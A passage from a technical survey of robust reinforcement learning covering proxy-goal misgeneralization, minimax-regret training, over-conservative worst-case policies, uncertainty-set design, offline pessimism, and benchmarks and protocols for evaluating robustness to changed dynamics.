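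The general versions of the two earlier theorems about the mouse use these classes. Suppose a fraction α of training levels and a larger fraction β of levels in later use are C-distinguishing, the rest are non-distinguishing, and training may stop at any policy within ε of the optimum for its objective. If α ≤ ε, training on average return can produce a policy that pursues the proxy goal and loses more than βC in later use. Training on regret limits the loss to ε if the agent can observe the level. For α = 0.01, ε = 0.02, β = 1 and C = 0.5, the loss can exceed 0.5 after training on average return but is at most 0.02 after training on regret. If the adversary finds only levels within δ of the agent's largest regret, the limit rises to ε + δ. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove a converse, that any policy protected against every change in the distribution of levels must be a minimax regret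 policy. The worst-case rule doesn't provide this protection when the best return is low in some levels, because those levels can determine the minimum whatever the agent does elsewhere.

They tested the theory in three grid worlds. In each, they varied the level generator's share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%, then tested the agents on distinguishing levels. The last column gives the approximate share at which domain randomization began to produce agents that pursued the true goal.

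| World | True goal | Proxy goal | Distinguishing levels | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | Cheese elsewhere | 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese and dish apart | 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests with keys | Collect keys | 10 keys and 3 chests instead of 3 keys and 10 chests | 10% |

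Below these shares, the agents still did well on ordinary levels, and on distinguishing levels they earned high returns for the proxy goal. They had therefore learned to navigate, but toward the wrong target. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried training for much longer in one world, Cheese on a Dish, and it helped only slightly.

The experiments compared domain randomization with robust level replay and ACCEL, using two estimates of regret. The first subtracts the current policy's average return from the best possible return, computed exactly by solving each maze with a graph algorithm. The second subtracts the same average from the highest return the agent has ever achieved in that level.

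The regret-based methods usually trained on a much larger share of distinguishing levels than the generator produced. In Cheese in the Corner, all of them produced agents that pursued the true goal when distinguishing levels made up 1% of the generator's output. ACCEL with exact regret did so in all three worlds at every positive share tested, down to one level in 100,000. Level replay with estimated regret was the least robust of these methods.

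In Keys and Chests, however, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than domain randomization. Chests are scarce in the distinguishing levels, so the agent rarely opens many by chance. Suppose each chest is worth 1 and the agent could open three but has never opened more than one. If it opens one every time, its estimated regret is 0, although its true regret is 2. ACCEL then edits other levels instead, so its freedom to change the training levels makes the underestimate more harmful.

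Both the theory and the experiments assume that the agent can train in distinguishing levels. In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits couldn't turn a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one, so no method could succeed when the generator produced no distinguishing levels. When the edits could move the cheese away from the corner, ACCEL could succeed even with such a generator. But a designer who has never thought of this kind of change may build a simulator that can't make it.

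The other assumption is that the reward is correct in those levels. Designers tend to check rewards in common situations, while a regret-seeking adversary searches for rare ones. If the reward is wrong in those rare situations, the adversary can fill training with levels that teach the agent the wrong behavior.

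## Why worst-case policies are often too cautious

A robust policy is conservative if it gives up return in likely environments to guard against unlikely or impossible ones. The yard robot that always waits earns 1 per trip, while Careful averages 6.78. In 2006, Xu and Mannor warned in *The Robustness-Performance Tradeoff in Markov Decision Processes* that worst-case analysis can produce policies that are mediocre under every possible model. They added that the result depends heavily on the uncertainty set, which designers often choose ad hoc. Much of the excess caution comes from the set rather than the worst-case rule, and it has several causes with different remedies.

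### One hopeless environment

As the first section showed, removing the locked gate from the set changes the worst-case choice from Wait to Careful. Careful earns 1 point less than Wait at a locked gate, which lowers the average by 0.02 points per trip, but its results in the other environments raise the average by 5.80 points. Careful is also the minimax regret choice, even when the locked gate stays in the set.

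Removing a hopeless environment is safe only if a wrong action there does little harm. If a moving robot crashed into the locked gate and lost 300 points, Careful would average 0.90 × 7 + 0.08 × 6 − 0.02 × 300 = 0.78, and waiting would be better even on average. The designer also has to know that the environment is hopeless, since one that no agent has solved yet may just be difficult.

### More uncertainty than the evidence supports

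Confidence sets are often larger than a guarantee requires, for the reasons given in the section on building them from data. They also treat all the models they contain alike, even if the designer has good reason to think some are less likely.

*Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Xu and Mannor, 2010) reduces this excess caution by using nested uncertainty sets, each with its own confidence level. Suppose the chance of slipping on a ramp is at most 0.5, and there is at least a 90% probability that it is no more than 0.05. With a single set, the robot has to plan for a chance of 0.5. With two nested sets, the worst average chance is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.095. But the designer has to trust the 90% figure, and the guarantee is an average over possible ramps, so the robot still slips half the time on the worst ramp.

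*The Value of Human Expertise* (2026) uses an expert's guess of an upper bound on the nominal problem's optimal value to shrink the uncertainty set. Since the guess may be wrong, the designer also sets a parameter that limits the resulting disappointment. When this parameter is zero, the method solves the ordinary robust problem over the full set. As the parameter grows, the solution approaches the one for the smaller set, which offers less protection against a bad guess.

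### Worst cases that cannot occur together

Rectangular sets let the adversary choose the worst case in every state at once. Suppose a robot crosses ten squares, and the designer's estimates of the time for each square have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of one second. A rectangular set that contains all ten true times with 95% confidence must allow an error of 2.8 seconds per square, or 28 seconds in total.

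An ellipsoid with the same confidence allows only 13.5 seconds in total, because it excludes cases in which all ten errors are large. Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024), in *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs*, note that for large samples, ellipsoids are the smallest possible confidence sets for transition probabilities. But they link the states, so robust value iteration generally can't find their worst case. (The true total exceeds its estimate by more than 5.2 seconds only 5% of the time, so even the ellipsoid is larger than this particular guarantee requires.)

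Factor sets are a compromise, since they link states and often remain tractable. In *Robust Markov Decision Process*, Goyal and Grand-Clément compare them with state-rectangular sets on two tasks. The first is deciding when to repair a machine that wears out in eight stages. The second is choosing a low, medium or high drug dose for a patient, where higher doses earn less reward and death ends all reward. The table shows the results when probabilities can deviate by up to 0.09. Returns are percentages of what the nominal policy, which is optimal for the nominal model, earns under that model. The last column is based on 10,000 randomly drawn models in which every probability could vary separately within this limit.

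| Task and set | Robust policy, nominal model | Robust policy, worst case | Nominal policy, worst case | Robust policy, random models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine, factor set | 100.00 | 90.04 | 90.04 | 97.55 |
| Machine, state set | 97.81 | 86.62 | 85.46 | 95.79 |
| Patient, factor set | 92.92 | 36.56 | 35.63 | 73.77 |
| Patient, state set | 89.56 | 38.69 | 31.51 | 64.94 |

In the machine task, the robust policy for the factor set is the same as the nominal policy, so planning for the worst case changes nothing. The state set leads to a different policy that does worse under the nominal model and on random models. In the patient task, the factor-set policy earns about 9 points more than the state-set policy on random models. The state-set policy has a worst-case value of 38.69 and the factor-set policy has 36.56, but these values are computed over different sets, so they don't show that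 the state-set policy is more robust. The two sets also limit the total deviation differently, so rectangularity may not explain the whole gap.

To use factor sets, the designer must find suitable factors. Goyal and Grand-Clément fitted 12 to the machine model and 8 to the patient model, with small errors, and treated the weights that combine them as known. If the weights are wrong, the true model may lie outside the set. *Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) instead describes uncertainty through the parameters of the equations of motion. The resulting sets are narrower and less conservative, but often not rectangular either.

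### Dynamics that change too fast

Many algorithms for deep RL agents let the adversary choose new physical parameters at every step. A pendulum's mass and length could then jump between extremes many times per second, whereas a real pendulum changes slowly through wear. This extra freedom can matter because the mass affects the dynamics in every state, so the uncertainty set isn't rectangular. With a rectangular set, it would make no difference for a stationary policy.

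Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues limit the change in the environment parameter θ to a distance L per step. They add θ to the state, and the adversary chooses only the change b:

v(s, θ) = max over a of min over ‖b‖ ≤ L of (r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a, θ + b) · v(s′, θ + b)).

If the agent can observe θ, repeated updates converge to a unique solution. Otherwise, a policy based only on s may not be optimal, and the updates may not converge.

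They added this limit to M2TD3, the worst-case method from the section on deep agents, and tested it on five simulated robots with three uncertain parameters each. Each parameter was scaled to range from 0 to 1 and L was 0.001, so a parameter needed at least 1,000 steps to cross its range. Scores are averaged over the robots and scaled so that ordinary TD3 scores 0 and M2TD3 scores 1.

| Method | Worst case, slow changes | Worst case, fixed parameters | Average, fixed parameters |
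|---|---|---|---|
| M2TD3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Domain randomization | 1.47 | 0.52 | 1.68 |
| With limit, agent sees only s | 2.90 | 1.02 | 2.91 |
| With limit, agent also sees its last state and action | 2.10 | 0.58 | 2.23 |
| With limit, agent sees θ | 3.07 | 0.39 | 3.12 |

The simplest version nearly tripled the average score without lowering the mean worst-case score for fixed parameters. However, the ant's worst-case score fell from 1.00 to −0.06, possibly because an adversary that can only move slowly seldom holds the parameters at their worst values for a whole run. The scores also vary widely between training runs, especially for the humanoid.

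The designer has to choose L, and the guarantee doesn't cover parameters that change faster than L allows. Zouitine and colleagues found that their agents still did better than the others when the parameters changed at random by up to 0.1 per step, 100 times the training limit. But random changes are easier to withstand than changes an adversary chooses.

### Ties that the worst case cannot break

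The worst-case rule can't choose between policies with the same lowest return. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two actions. The first leads to a rewarding state with an unknown probability ξ between 0 and 0.5, and the second leads there with probability 2ξ. Both have a worst-case return of 0, at ξ = 0. But at ξ = 0.25 and a discount factor of γ = 0.9, always taking the second action has an expected return of 4.50, while always taking the first has one of 2.90.

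One policy strictly dominates another if it does at least as well under every model in the set and better under at least one. A best-effort policy is one that no other policy strictly dominates. Abate and colleagues prove that every robust MDP with a state-rectangular set has a policy that is both best-effort and optimal in the worst case. They find it as follows:

1. Compute the policies with the highest worst-case return. If there is only one, stop.
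2. Among these, keep the policies with the highest return under the most favourable model. If only one is left, stop.
3. Otherwise, compare how quickly the remaining policies' values rise as the model moves away from the worst case, and keep those that improve fastest. If there is still a tie, make a similar comparison near the best case.

They tested this on a slippery grid of 10,000 squares. In every square, some actions had a fixed chance of slipping, and others had an uncertain chance that was never higher than that. PRISM, a standard program for analyzing MDPs, chose the better action in between 21% and 85% of the squares, depending on the order in which the file listed the actions. The second step raised this to 100% and added about 11% to the computing time, though on small grids it nearly doubled the time.

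This method can't help the yard robot because it never gives up any worst-case return. The Wait policy is the only one with the highest worst-case return, so it is already best-effort. Abate and colleagues suggest extending the method to policies that are nearly optimal in the worst case, which would require deciding how much worst-case return to give up for a higher return in other cases.

### Measuring the trade-off

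Xu and Mannor had already proposed a way to make that decision. They maximize

w · (nominal return) + (1 − w) · (worst-case return)

for every weight w between 0 and 1. The solutions form a frontier of policies for which neither return can rise without lowering the other. If only the rewards are uncertain, a single run of a modified linear-programming algorithm finds the whole frontier, so the designer can look at all the options before choosing one.

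In one example, a machine becomes more expensive to run as it wears out, and its running cost becomes more uncertain. The operator can replace it at any stage for a known price. The policy that minimizes nominal cost has a nominal cost of 16.79 and a worst-case cost of 29.28. The policy that minimizes worst-case cost has a nominal cost of 18.76 and a worst-case cost of 25.68. Choosing the second policy over the first therefore raises the nominal cost by 12% and lowers the worst-case cost by 12%.

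Such results are easier to compare as break-even probabilities. Suppose that either the nominal model or the worst case will occur. If a robust policy's return is c lower than the nominal policy's under the nominal model and g higher in the worst case, the robust policy has the higher average return when the probability of the worst case is above c/(c + g). This measure is rough because the two policies may have different worst models.

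| Robust policy | Nominal loss | Worst-case gain | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yard: Careful instead of Fast, no locked gate in the set | 3 | 6 | 33% |
| Machine maintenance (Xu and Mannor) | 1.97 | 3.60 | 35% |
| Patient, state set | 10.44 | 7.18 | 59% |
| Machine repair, state set | 2.19 | 1.16 | 65% |
| Patient, factor set | 7.08 | 0.93 | 88% |
| Yard: Wait instead of Fast, locked gate in the set | 9 | 1 | 90% |

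By this measure, the factor set also led to a bad tradeoff for the patient. The policy gave up 7 points under the nominal model to gain less than 1 point in the worst case. A more realistic set doesn't prevent this, because the worst-case rule picks the policy with the highest minimum, however much that policy loses under the nominal model.

Using the frontier doesn't correct a badly chosen uncertainty set either. If normal ground is the nominal model and the locked gate is in the set, Careful has a nominal return of 7 and a worst-case return of 0. Fast has a nominal return of 10 and the same worst case, so Careful isn't on the frontier. Every weight selects Fast, Wait or a mixture of them. If the designer removes the gate from the set, Careful joins the frontier and Wait is no longer on it.

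When transitions are uncertain, the best trade-off between nominal and worst-case return can require memory. In Xu and Mannor's example, the agent reaches a state where it can take a certain reward of 5 or a gamble worth 8 under the nominal model and 4 in the worst case. One route to this state is impossible under the nominal model. An agent that arrives that way should take the 5, because its choice affects only the worst-case return. An agent that arrives by the ordinary route should gamble if both returns have equal weight, since 8 + 4 is more than 5 + 5. The right action therefore depends on how the agent reached the state, which can make the problem intractable.

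*Flexible Near Optimal Policies under Model Uncertainty* (2026) argues that both worst-case and average objectives can select a policy that falls far below the optimum under some model. It therefore limits the shortfall in each model separately, which amounts to limiting regret.

### Pessimism when learning from a fixed dataset

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns only from recorded data. Most methods are pessimistic by design about actions the data don't cover. Ni and colleagues formulate this approach as a robust MDP whose uncertainty set contains the models consistent with the dataset. The worst-case policy tends to avoid untried actions, as in the slot-machine example from the section on risk.

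Their own method, NEUBAY, trains the Bayesian agent described in that section. It represents the plausible models with 100 neural networks trained on the data. For each simulated run, it draws one network and keeps it until the end.

Without pessimism, offline agents tend to overestimate the value of unfamiliar actions and then choose them. NEUBAY counters this with long simulated runs. After H steps, the agent's own value estimate has a weight of only γᴴ, which at γ = 0.99 is 95% after 5 steps but 13% after 200. The rest comes from simulated rewards, which are more reliable as long as the networks are accurate. A run therefore stops early if the networks' predictions differ more than they do anywhere in the dataset. Lowering this cutoff to the 90th percentile of disagreement ended runs sooner and reduced the average score on 12 locomotion datasets from 80.1 to 22.5.

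| Benchmark | Datasets | NEUBAY | Best pessimistic method that uses a learned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL locomotion | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Adroit (robotic manipulation) | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| AntMaze (maze navigation) | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 |

NEUBAY scored lower than the best pessimistic method on all four averages, by a wide margin in the mazes. It was among the best methods on 5 of 11 low-quality datasets and 5 of 7 medium-quality datasets with moderate coverage, but on only 3 of 15 with narrow coverage. Staying close to the data limits an agent when the recorded behaviour was poor. When that behaviour was good but covered few situations, departing from it is risky and offers less to gain.

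Ni and colleagues also added penalties of different sizes to NEUBAY without changing the rest of the method. On the D4RL locomotion datasets, small penalties barely changed the average score, while the largest lowered it from 80.1 to 57.4. The effect on individual datasets varied far more. For a hopper trained on medium-quality data, a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. The right amount of pessimism therefore depends on the dataset. Ni and colleagues tuned two other settings for each dataset by testing policies in the real environment, as is common in this field, but a designer who can't experiment there can't tune settings this way.

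### When robustness costs little

The main defence of worst-case policies is that they give up some average return in exchange for a guarantee. A lower nominal return doesn't by itself show that a policy is too cautious. That also depends on whether the models it guards against are realistic and how much it improves return under them.

Sometimes robustness sacrifices almost no performance under the nominal model. *Optimality of Linear Policies in Distributionally Robust Linear Quadratic Control* (2025) studies linear systems with quadratic costs and an uncertain noise distribution. Under mild conditions, the worst distribution is Gaussian with a mean of zero and at least as much variance as the nominal one in every direction. The robust controller is therefore an ordinary linear quadratic Gaussian (LQG) controller designed for noisier conditions. In LQG control, the feedback gain doesn't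 depend on the amount of noise, so robustness changes only how the controller estimates the state from its measurements. If the controller observes the state exactly, the robust and nominal controllers are the same.

Robustness can even improve ordinary performance if the nominal model is a poor approximation. Designers often merge similar states to make a large problem manageable, which introduces errors. *RAAM* (Petrik and Subramanian, 2014) treats these errors as an adversary's choices, which tightens the bound on the policy's loss by a factor of 1/(1 − γ), or 100 when the discount factor γ is 0.99. This improves the guarantee, but the actual improvement in performance may be much smaller. RARL's deep agents provide some direct evidence, since they earned higher average returns than ordinary ones on the harder tasks even without disturbances.

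*Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives a condition under which robust planning is unnecessary. Let σ be the radius of the uncertainty set, and let H₀ measure how much the current state affects later reward under the nominal model. Then some policy that is optimal for the nominal model has a worst-case average reward within σH₀ of the best possible. With σ = 0.01 and H₀ = 10, that policy loses at most 0.1 in reward per step, so an ordinary planner is enough if the designer can tolerate that loss. If σH₀ is larger than the tolerance, the nominal policy may still be good enough, but this bound does not guarantee it.

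A nominal policy can do much worse than a robust one in the worst case when it relies on favourable outcomes that the adversary can make less likely. *Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) compares the two kinds of policy in three small models. In the worst case, the nominal policies earned −2, −1 and 0.1 per step, while the robust ones earned 0, −0.075 and 0.4. A designer can check for this problem by comparing the nominal policy's worst-case return with the robust value. If the two are close, the nominal policy already provides nearly all the protection available within the uncertainty set.

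## Measuring robustness to changed dynamics

Researchers can't compute a neural policy's worst-case return exactly, so they estimate it by running the policy under changed dynamics. The estimate depends on which changes they try and how they combine the returns into one score.

### What a test has to specify

A test can change the agent's observations, its actions, the transition probabilities or the rewards, either during training or only afterwards (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022, *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities*). To test changed dynamics, the tester has to choose which parameters to vary and over what range. *RRLS* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) varies the torso mass of a four-legged robot from 0.1 to 3.0, up to nine times its normal value of 0.33. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) mostly keeps the gravity, body shape and motor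 strength of its walking robots within 40% of normal, so a policy could pass its test and fail the one in *RRLS*.

The parameters can stay fixed or change during an episode. In one set of tests, Chen and colleagues weaken a hopper's motors to 80% strength for the whole episode, weaken them gradually over 1,000 steps, or let their strength swing between 80% and 120% every 500 steps. The values can come from a fixed list, a random draw or an adversary that searches for values where the policy performs poorly.

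The tester also has to say whether the agent could train on the range of dynamics used in the test. If it could, the test measures how well the method solves a known robust problem. Otherwise, it measures how well the policy performs under dynamics it wasn't trained on.

### Five ways to score the same policies

The next table shows the yard policies' scores on normal ground, which is the nominal model, and on slippery ground, which is the changed model. This test does not include the locked gate.

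| Policy | Nominal return | Average over the grid | Worst point | Normalized worst case | Drop from nominal to worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 5.0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Careful | 7 | 6.5 | 6 | 1 | 14% |
| Wait | 1 | 1.0 | 1 | 0.17 | 0% |

The normalized score is

(worst return of the policy − worst return of ordinary training) / |worst return of a reference method − worst return of ordinary training|.

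Here Fast stands for ordinary training and Careful for the reference method. Normalizing lets researchers average over tasks with different reward scales, but it exaggerates small differences when the returns of Fast and Careful are close. If the test included the locked gate, Fast and Careful would both have a worst return of 0, so the score would be undefined.

The drop from nominal return has a different weakness, since it makes Wait look best. *Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts* (2025) uses this measure and reports that its method's return fell 19.3%, from 67.4 to 54.4, under mild changes to a robot's movement, while two other methods lost over half of theirs. The percentages are informative only together with the returns.

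Some researchers use less extreme scores than the single worst point. *RE-SAC* (2026) averages the worst quarter of 40 test tasks, which is the CVaR at λ = 0.25 with equal weights. On the ant robot, the method with the highest mean return averaged 383 on its worst quarter, against 1,208 for the paper's own method. *MSK-Bench* (Ou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) plots the success rate against the size of the disturbance and measures the area under the curve. A policy can fail completely at the largest disturbance and still get a middling score on this measure. For example, success rates of 90%, 80%, 50%, 20% and 0% at five equally spaced levels give a score of 0.49, almost the same as a 50% success rate at every level.

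### Errors in the worst-case score

A tester estimates the return in each environment from a limited number of episodes. The lowest of many noisy averages tends to come from an environment where the policy was unlucky, so on average it lies below the true minimum. Suppose a policy has an expected return of exactly 1,000 in every environment, and individual episodes vary with a standard deviation of 200. If the errors are normally distributed, the expected worst-case scores are:

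| Episodes per environment | 10 environments | 100 environments | 1,000 environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 862 | 776 | 710 |
| 20 | 931 | 888 | 855 |
| 100 | 969 | 950 | 935 |

The bias is smaller if one environment is clearly worse than the rest. The bias also lowers the scores of policies with more variable returns. Increasing the standard deviation from 200 to 400 would lower the score for 100 environments and five episodes from 776 to 551, although the expected returns are the same.

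The remedy is to run new episodes in the environment that scored lowest. Their average is an unbiased estimate of that environment's true return, but the environment may have scored lowest by chance, so its true return may be higher than the lowest on the grid. On average, the original score is therefore at or below the lowest true return, and the new score is at or above it.

Averaging over training runs before taking the minimum causes the opposite error. Suppose one training run produces a policy that earns 0 on low friction and 10 on high friction, and a second run produces a policy with those returns reversed. Both policies have a worst return of 0. If the tester first averages the two runs in each environment, both averages are 5, so the reported minimum is also 5.

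A coarse grid can also make a policy look more robust than it is. Suppose a walking robot falls only when its load weighs between 1.42 and 1.48 kg, because the load then swings in time with its steps. A test at every tenth of a kilogram would miss this. Fine grids quickly require a lot of computation. Testing ten values of each parameter takes 1,000 environments with three parameters and a million with six.

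An adversary can search between grid points, but a weak one misses the worst cases and leaves the score too high. Zouitine and colleagues ran policies from two methods described earlier, RARL and the noisy-action method, each against the adversary it had trained with. The noisy-action policies earned more than RARL's on four of five robots, including 10,990 compared with −74 on the half-cheetah. Yet on a grid of physical parameters, RARL had the better worst-case score on all five. Zouitine and colleagues note that the two adversaries have different powers, so the returns against them can't be used to rank the methods.

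A better test is to freeze the policy and train a new adversary against it, as in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*. The policy's return against this adversary is still only an upper estimate of its worst-case return.

### Benchmark suites from 2020 to 2025

*An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (2020) introduced the Real-World RL suite, which separates several obstacles to using reinforcement learning on real systems so that researchers can study them individually or together. Physical parameters can change between episodes, at random or in cycles. The suite also combines several obstacles at three levels of difficulty, and returns collapsed under these combinations. The scores are now mainly of historical interest, and according to Chen and colleagues, the evaluation included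 no robust algorithms.

*Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection* included robust methods, which performed about as well as leading methods not designed for robustness. Agents coped better with disturbed actions than with disturbed observations or dynamics.

Zouitine and colleagues designed their 2024 suite specifically for worst-case methods. It has six MuJoCo tasks and two kinds of uncertainty set. One kind varies up to three physical parameters, such as friction and the mass of a limb, and the other has an adversary apply forces, as in RARL. They compared five methods on five of the tasks, using the sets with three physical parameters. All methods used TD3 as their base and trained for five million steps, with ten runs each. Scores are normalized so that ordinary TD3 gets 0 and M2TD3 gets 1.

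| Method | Worst case | Spread between runs, worst case | Average over the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TD3 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Domain randomization | 0.52 | 1.16 | 1.68 |
| M2TD3 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| RARL | 0.33 | 0.73 | −0.30 |
| Noisy actions | −0.58 | 0.45 | −0.58 |

Domain randomization had the best average on every robot and a better worst case than RARL on three of the five. RARL's average was lower than ordinary TD3's on three robots.

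The ranking is two years old, and noise makes parts of it unreliable. On the task where a humanoid has to stand up, the worst-case scores were 1.0 ± 3.32 for M2TD3 and 0.0 ± 2.27 for TD3. If these spreads are standard deviations, the standard error of the difference is about 1.3, which is larger than the difference of 1.0.

*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) broadened the range of disturbances. Its suite of over 60 tasks can disturb observations, rewards, actions or dynamics, at random or through an adversary, at every step or only occasionally. It distinguishes tests where the disturbance is also present during training from tests where it appears only afterwards.

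On the half-cheetah, random noise in observations or actions quickly lowered the returns of PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, especially if it had trained without noise. In another experiment, a large language model used a description of the task, the current state and the reward to generate a false state for the agent to observe. These false states lowered PPO's return on the ant more than uniform noise within the same limits did.

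Gu and colleagues tested the robust methods with disturbances that were also present in training. One of them, OMPO, lost much of its return when gravity and wind, or the robot's body shape, kept changing. These experiments measure how well an agent learns under disturbances, but not how well a finished policy performs under unfamiliar dynamics.

### Seventeen robust algorithms under one protocol

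The largest comparison so far is *RobustRLlib*, which appeared in October 2026. It covers 17 robust algorithms, six standard ones and 273 perturbation settings. The main experiment uses 14 of the robust algorithms, all six standard ones and 220 of the settings. Half the settings are for online agents, which learn by interacting with a simulator, and half are for offline agents, which learn from a fixed dataset. Each setting changes one factor, such as gravity or motor strength, and Chen and colleagues group the settings into four levels by the size of the change. For walking robots, the levels are changes of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% in either direction.

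Each algorithm had five training runs, with 20 test episodes per setting. On the walking tasks, a random policy scores 0 and an expert policy scores 100. The robust algorithms scored 10.3 points higher than the standard ones under the mildest changes and 5.1 points higher under the most severe. Both groups scored much lower as the changes grew.

This comparison mixes online and offline learners, whose tasks partly differ. Six of the 14 robust algorithms learn online, but only two of the six standard ones do. Comparing each robust algorithm with the standard algorithm it builds on is more informative. The table shows both comparisons, with 95% intervals.

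| Type of robust method | Gain over its own base algorithm | Gain over the average of all six standard ones |
|---|---|---|
| Online, changes the learning rule or the observations | 5.5 (2.8 to 8.3) | 9.5 (7.2 to 11.8) |
| Online, changes the simulated dynamics | 6.6 (3.8 to 9.6) | 9.6 (7.3 to 11.8) |
| Offline, changes the learning rule | 3.8 (0.8 to 6.4) | 2.9 (1.3 to 4.4) |
| Offline, changes the data | −0.1 (−2.7 to 2.1) | 7.6 (4.2 to 11.1) |
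| Offline, generates future states with a learned model | 2.5 (−0.3 to 4.9) | 9.8 (7.9 to 11.7) |

The last type has the largest gain over the standard average, but most of that gain comes from a strong base algorithm. The first column covers only ten methods, with just one method for each of two offline types. The intervals reflect variation between training runs, so they don't show whether the gains would carry over to other tasks.

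The methods also trained under different conditions. ATLA, which trains an agent against an adversary that alters its observations, trained for about five million steps, while its base algorithm, PPO, trained for two million. Chen and colleagues took both budgets from ATLA's original release, but the extra training could explain part of ATLA's gain. Domain randomization may have been at a disadvantage on the walking robots, because it trained only on changes of up to 10% and three of the four test levels were outside that range. The benchmark doesn't show how well it would have done with a tuned range.

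A second experiment compared sources of disturbance across 44 settings on the hopper. Among the online methods, domain randomization did best under changed dynamics and delays, although it targets only dynamics. A version of ATLA with memory and a smoothing penalty did best under disturbed observations and actions, although its target was observations. Among the offline methods, the best method depended on the source of disturbance. Chen and colleagues conclude that a method's stated target doesn't reliably predict where it helps. The target is still some guide, since in the main experiment the methods that modelled or varied the dynamics did best under changed dynamics.

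Combined disturbances were harder. One test on the hopper varied friction, mass and motor strength together, and added pushes, motor noise and delays of one or two steps. Another changed several properties of a robot arm that pushes objects. Chen and colleagues tested the strongest online and offline methods, and both fell below half of their nominal scores. Changed dynamics lowered scores the most, but delays alone cut the hopper's score by about two thirds.

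A policy can also earn high returns while behaving unsafely. In a drawer-opening task with unfamiliar dynamics, domain randomization and a robust safe method both succeeded about 99.6% of the time. The safe method stayed within the limit on joint strain in 84% of episodes, while domain randomization never did.

The main scores are averages over settings, so they show how much robust methods help on average, not how high their worst-case returns are.

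### A protocol for comparing methods

The following steps avoid most of these problems. The example is a new robust method for a hopper with uncertain friction, mass and motor strength.

1. Write down the changes before training. State each parameter's range, whether it can change during an episode, and who chooses it. Where possible, base the ranges on measurements of a real system.
2. Separate the tuning and test ranges. For instance, train and tune every method with parameters between 0.8 and 1.2 times normal, and keep a grid from 0.6 to 1.4 for the final test. Use new grid points even inside the tuning range, and report results inside and outside that range separately.
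3. Include ordinary training and domain randomization with the same base algorithm. Try several widths for domain randomization, such as 5%, 10% and 20%, and choose between them by the same score used to tune the robust method. Give all methods equal numbers of tuning trials and simulator steps, including the steps that train an adversary.
4. Choose the number of training runs from a pilot study. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of s, detecting a true difference of d with 80% probability takes about 16(s/d)² runs per method at the usual 5% significance level. For the gap between M2TD3 and domain randomization on the walker in the 2024 suite, this gives about 23 runs, compared with the ten used.
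5. Freeze the final policies and run 20 episodes at every grid point. For each policy, retest the ten lowest points with 200 new episodes each, choose the lowest, and estimate its return from another 200. Search for worse points nearby. If the dynamics can change during an episode, also train several new adversaries against each frozen policy.
6. Calculate every score separately for each training run, then average over runs. Report the nominal return, the grid average, the average of the worst quarter and the worst point, all in the original units and with confidence intervals. Add normalized scores only alongside these figures.
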